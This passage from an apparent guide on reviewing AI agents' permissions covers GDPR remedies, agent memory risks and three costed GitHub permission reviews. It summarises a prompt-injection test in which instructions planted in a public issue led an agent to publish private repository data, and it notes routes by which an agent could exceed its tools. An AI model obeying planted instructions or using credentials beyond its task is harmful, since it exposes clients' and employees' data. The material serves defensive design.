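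Withdrawing a permission stops the agent from reading anything new, but it doesn't erase what the agent has already read. That information may remain in the current session, long-term memory, working files or an outside provider's logs. The AEPD gives the example of a customer service agent that keeps all its cases in one shared memory. A later customer might extract details of an earlier customer's case without the agent reopening the earlier file.

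The AEPD recommends separating memories, setting strict retention periods and deleting unused entries, or switching stored memory off. When a permission ends, the company should also close the session, delete the working files and trace any copies the agent passed to other agents. These steps cannot recall an email that has left the company. A boundary check that removes sensitive data before the agent sees it avoids much of the problem.

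When applying the Rule of Two, the next reviewer should count any private data the agent remembers, even if the personnel folder is now closed.

### Complaint and remedy

An employee will rarely notice that an agent has read her message, because the message stays where it was. The company can tell staff in advance which agents read which mailboxes and why. Under the GDPR, she can also ask what personal data the company holds about her, and it must normally answer within a month. The AEPD says companies must set up agents' memory and logs in a way that lets the companies handle such requests.

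In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that its staff had looked up his customer data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why they had done so, but usually not who they were. By the same reasoning, an employee could ask when and why an agent opened her messages. Her company would struggle to answer without a log and a written statement of purpose.

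She also needs a way to change the result. If somebody filed her message outside the personnel folder by mistake, the company can correct the label and delete what the agent stored. If the permission itself was too wide, someone other than the original approver should lead a new review of it. Millstone and colleagues say people need a way to contest a wrong label or scope. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

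A permission system can block access to a folder in seconds, while a lawsuit can take years. But a court is independent of the company. It hears both sides and can make a binding decision, award compensation and order the company to produce evidence. Under the GDPR, the employee can go to court or complain to a data protection authority.

Compensation may be hard to get. In a 2023 case against Austrian Post, the Court of Justice held that a person can get compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if they suffered some damage, although the damage need not be serious. An employee may find damage difficult to prove if an agent read her message but no colleague saw it, so deleting the data and narrowing the agent's permission may help her more than a claim for compensation.

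A judgment can also help people who never sued, as the SyRI ruling did by removing the system's legal basis for everyone. If a company answers an employee's complaint by excluding only her messages from the agent's access, her colleagues remain exposed. A successful complaint should therefore lead the company to reconsider the permission for all of them.

These protections do not cover all affected parties. The prices in a supplier's confidential price list are unlikely to be personal data, so if an agent reads them, the supplier may have to rely on its contract with the company.

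## Three permission requests reviewed from start to finish

Software developers use GitHub to store and share code, and they keep each project in a repository. GitHub publicly documents what its tools and permissions allow, so a coding assistant connected to a developer's GitHub account is a good test of the whole review.

The assistant uses GitHub through the GitHub MCP Server, which offers GitHub's functions as tools. Suppose the developer connects it using a classic token, GitHub's older type of credential, with the broad "repo" scope. As in the earlier example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, the assistant then has about 40 tools in every repository the developer can access, but it needs only two to summarise the open issues (bug reports and suggestions) in one repository.

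The token also allows actions that the tools don't. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the same scope covers managing collaborators and webhooks, which send automatic messages to other systems. An agent that obtained the token, for example through a command line, could use those powers. Yet the server's documentation (GitHub, 2026) lists this scope under "Minimum scopes".

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a test in which researchers put malicious instructions in an issue in a public test repository, then asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the test account's private repositories and published personal information from them in the public one. The attack didn't rely on a bug in GitHub's server, and a token that could only read the public repository would have prevented it. The test used a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence of how often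 current agents would follow such instructions.

In the three reviews below, the developer's company has 50 repositories. Two are public and 48 are private, and some of the private ones hold clients' code. The trial results, probabilities and sums of money are illustrative. Staff time costs €60 an hour, or €1 a minute, and the losses include clients' losses.

### Summarising the open issues

The developer wants a summary of the open issues in one public project. The broad token is already on their computer, so they propose using it with the server in read-only mode, which removes the write tools. The agent would still have about 25 read tools and could use them in all 48 private repositories.

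Nothing in those repositories helps to summarise a public project's issues, so the request fails the necessity step. The reviewer replaces the token with a fine-grained one. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that the owner can limit such a token to chosen repositories and particular permissions, such as reading issues.

The new token is slightly broader than it sounds, because every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories on GitHub. This exposes nobody's secrets, but the agent could encounter hostile text outside the project. When an agent has a fine-grained token, the server shows it every tool, and GitHub enforces the token's limits when the agent makes a call (GitHub, 2026). The reviewer therefore also sets the server to offer only the two tools the task needs.

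The server has a "lockdown mode" that restricts content from people who can't change the project's code. It would keep out much of the hostile text, but outsiders file most of this project's bug reports, so the summary would be almost useless.

| Entry | Reviewer's record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A list of the project's open issues, grouped by subject, for the developer, today |
| Suitability | The agent grouped 47 of 50 old issues correctly (illustrative) |
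| Alternatives | Reading tools in all 50 repositories did no better in the trial; lockdown mode left out too many issues |
| Balance | Saves 20 minutes, or €20. A 2% chance of a misleading summary that wastes an hour: 2% × €60 = €1.20. Net benefit: €18.80 (illustrative) |
| Autonomy | No approvals during the task; the developer reads the result |
| Conditions | Two tools, no private repositories, no command line or web access, a new session |
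| Expiry | The end of the session |
| Decision | Approved in this narrower form |

GitHub's links for setting up a token in advance specify its expiry in whole days, so a token for a two-minute summary may last at least a day. The developer has to delete it when the summary is finished.

If the developer had also asked for the writing tools and the private repositories, the expected loss would have outweighed the benefit. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak costing €50,000 is an expected loss of €50, and the summary is worth only €20.

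Now suppose the developer also wants the agent to compare the issues with the company's plans, which are in a private repository. The agent needs permission to read that repository, and its session then combines untrusted text with private data. The Rule of Two still permits the approval, as long as the agent can't send or change anything. The ban on web access, previously a minor precaution, becomes essential. The developer also has to post any public reply personally, because the agent may retain the plans after its access to them ends.

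### Fixing a failing build

A build is the automated process that turns code into a working program and tests it. The public project's build has failed, and the developer wants the agent to find the fault, fix it and merge the fix into the main code without waiting for anyone. The developer asks for every tool in the default set and the four build tools, limited to this project.

The default set has 41 tools in the June 2026 version of the server, including one for creating new repositories, but none that reads a build log. Adding the build tools brings the total to 45. The reviewer finds that six are enough to propose a correction:

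- two to find the failed build and read its log
- one to read the code
- one to create a branch, which is a separate line of work within the project
- one to put changes on that branch
- one to open a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept the changes

The agent needs permission to read build results and to write code and pull requests. GitHub requires a separate permission to edit the workflow files that define how it runs the build, and the agent does not get that permission. If the fault is in one of those files, the agent has to report it and stop.

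The reviewer then checks whether the agent needs to write to the project. In a trial with 40 old build failures, the agent fixed 32 when it could write to a branch, see the new result and try again. It fixed only 18 when it could read the project and give the developer a single draft. A third option is to work in a fork, a separate copy of the project. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* shows that someone who can only read a project may still propose changes from a fork. But the fork lacked settings that many builds needed, and the agent fixed only 22. Both alternatives leave too many failures unfixed, so write access passes the necessity test.

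Unsupervised merging does not pass. Checking the correction takes the developer 15 minutes, and the build can wait that long. The arithmetic also favours a check:

expected benefit = 80% × 120 minutes × €1 = €96

expected loss without a check = 1% × €20,000 = €200

expected loss with a check that catches nine bad changes in ten = 1% × 10% × €20,000 = €20

The check costs €15, so the net benefit is €96 − €20 − €15 = €61. Without the check, the agent would cost the company more than it saved.

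The agent also shouldn't use the developer's account. GitHub lets people who maintain or administer a project push directly to protected branches, so an agent acting as the developer might be able to skip the check. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a better credential, a token issued through a GitHub App, which expires after an hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. Any code the agent puts on its branch may run during the build, so the agent could indirectly use a password available to the build. The reviewer therefore requires builds on that branch to run without passwords or signing keys.

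| Entry | Reviewer's record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A correction that makes the public project's build pass, proposed to its maintainers today |
| Suitability | 32 of 40 old failures fixed (illustrative) |
| Alternatives | A draft from read-only access fixed 18; a fork fixed 22 (illustrative) |
| Balance | Net benefit of €61 with a check before merging; net loss of €104 without one (illustrative) |
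| Autonomy | The agent works alone on its branch; the developer checks and merges |
| Conditions | Six tools, one repository, no private data, no workflow files, no passwords in the build; a test that the token cannot change the main branch |
| Expiry | One hour, or when the agent opens the pull request if that is sooner |
| Decision | Approved without permission to merge |

This decision holds only if private data stays out of the session. If the agent had to read one of the project's components in a private repository to find the fault, it would have private data, a way to publish, and untrusted input, because the build log may contain text from outside packages. The Rule of Two forbids that combination without supervision.

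Balancing alone would still allow it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a €50,000 leak adds an expected loss of €50, which leaves a net benefit of €11. The developer's check before merging doesn't reduce this risk, because anyone can see what the agent pushes to a branch of a public repository before the developer reviews it.

A person therefore has to approve every set of changes before it leaves the private session. Four approvals of five minutes each cost €20. If the reviewer catches nine leaks in ten, the expected loss from leaks falls to €5 and the net benefit is €61 − €20 − €5 = €36. The original decision fails the proportionality test, but a version with more supervision passes it and has a higher net benefit.

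Automatic checks can help the person approving the changes. GitHub (2025) inspects tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This check might miss a client's unpublished code, which doesn't look like a password. Starting a new session wouldn't help if the agent needed the same private component again. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests that a trusted process could instead remove the private material and pass the rest to a separate session.

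### Tidying settings in every repository

The developer's last request is for an agent that gives the main branch the same name in all 50 repositories and switches off their wikis. This would be slightly more convenient for the company, but nobody is waiting for it.

GitHub's Maintain role, its second most powerful, can switch off a wiki. Renaming the main branch requires the Admin role, which can also delete a repository, transfer it to somebody else or make a private one public. Granting individual permissions instead of a role may not avoid this excess access. GitHub's documentation for an older, discontinued version puts changing, deleting and transferring a repository under a single "administration" permission, together with adding collaborators. The GitHub MCP Server has no tool for changing these settings, so the agent would have to use the credential through a command line, where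 limiting its MCP tools offers no protection.

The agent could instead list the changes for the developer to make, which would require only permission to read metadata (basic facts about each repository). The reviewer could therefore refuse the request at the necessity stage. But making the changes by hand would take the developer two minutes per repository, and the point of the request is to save that time, so the reviewer goes on to weigh the request.

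benefit = 50 × 2 minutes × €1 = €100

expected loss = 0.2% × €100,000 = €200

The 0.2% is the chance that the agent does serious harm with its extra powers, such as publishing a client's code. The reviewer doesn't need to believe that exact figure. The request breaks even at a chance of €100 ÷ €100,000, or 1 in 1,000, and the company would need about 3,000 clean runs of the whole job to show that the real chance is lower. That much testing isn't worth doing to save 100 minutes.

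Supervision doesn't help much. Checking each change before it happens takes about 90 seconds, so checking all 50 costs €75. Even if the checks caught nine serious mistakes in ten, the net benefit would be €100 − €75 − €20 = €5.

Some of the harm is reversible, but not the worst of it. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, the company could restore some deleted repositories within 90 days, but would permanently lose the teams' permissions. GitHub also lets an organisation's owners reserve the powers to delete and transfer repositories for themselves, according to *Setting permissions for deleting or transferring repositories*. If those two powers account for a quarter of the expected loss, €150 remains. The agent could still make a private repository public, and a stranger could copy it before anyone noticed.

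| Entry | Reviewer's record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | One name for the main branch and no wikis, in all 50 repositories |
| Suitability | Correct changes in ten of ten test repositories (illustrative) |
| Alternatives | The Maintain role cannot rename the main branch; a prepared list works but takes the developer 100 minutes |
| Balance | €100 − €200 = a net loss of €100 (illustrative) |
| Autonomy | None; a person makes the changes |
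| Conditions | The agent may read metadata to prepare the list, but not code |
| Expiry | When the list is finished |
| Decision | Administrative access refused; permission to prepare the list approved |

The result of the balancing stage depends on the private repositories. If all 50 were already public, the agent could not expose a client's code, and the worst loss might be €10,000. The expected loss would be 0.2% × €10,000 = €20, leaving a net benefit of €80. Approval would then depend on the company's ceilings. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives an example of a ceiling that forbids administrative changes. Under that ceiling, the company would still refuse the request, even though it had passed every other stage.

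### The same requests under least privilege or a ceiling alone

Least privilege alone gives the agent the narrowest access that completes the job as the developer described it. For a ceiling alone, suppose software approves everything requested except what the limits from the same example forbid: deleting repositories, making administrative changes and combining all three properties in the Rule of Two. The full review applies these limits too, after its other questions.

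| Request | Full review | Least privilege alone | Ceiling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise issues | Two read-only tools, no private repositories | The same access | Reading tools in all 50 repositories |
| Fix the build | Six tools in one repository; the developer merges | Seven tools in one repository, including merging; no check required | All 45 tools in one repository; no check required |
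| Tidy settings | Refused; the agent prepares a list | Administrative access to all 50 repositories | Refused |

The ceiling would wrongly allow read-only access to everything for the summary, because that isn't a forbidden combination of permissions. The agent would have access to untrusted text and private data but no way to publish them, so the software would let it read 48 private repositories that the task doesn't need.

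For the build, the agent keeps the merging tool under least privilege because the developer's description of the job included merging. If somebody rewrote the job as "propose a correction", least privilege would give the agent the same six tools as the full review. But least privilege gives nobody a reason to rewrite the job, whereas the full review includes a separate check of whether the agent needs to act without approval. The ceiling also permits unsupervised merging because the session contains no private data.

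The settings request passes the least-privilege test because no smaller permission is enough to rename the main branch. That test doesn't involve comparing the 100 minutes saved with the risk to clients. The request fails both the full review and the ceiling, but it would fail the ceiling however large the benefit was. If all the repositories were public, the ceiling would cost the company the €80 net benefit.

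### How much reviewing each request deserves

A 19-minute review at €1 a minute would cancel out the whole benefit of the issue summary. The company should therefore spend perhaps 30 minutes writing a fixed rule that lets an agent use the two tools to read issues in one public project. The benefit of two summaries would cover the cost of writing the rule, and software can approve each later request in seconds.

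Fixing builds deserves more work at the start. Spending half a day on the trial and testing the token costs €240, but the company recovers €61 per request, so four requests cover it. For each new failure after that, the developer needs only a minute or two to confirm that it fits the approved arrangement, plus the 15 minutes for checking the correction. If the agent needs private code, someone independent should first review the new arrangement, which might take an hour.

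Software that enforces the ceiling can refuse the settings request immediately, and the company should normally accept that refusal. If the developer proposed changing the ceiling, an independent person might spend an hour reviewing the proposal. For a single job with no private repositories, that hour would reduce the benefit from €80 to €20, so reconsidering the ceiling makes sense only if similar jobs come up regularly.
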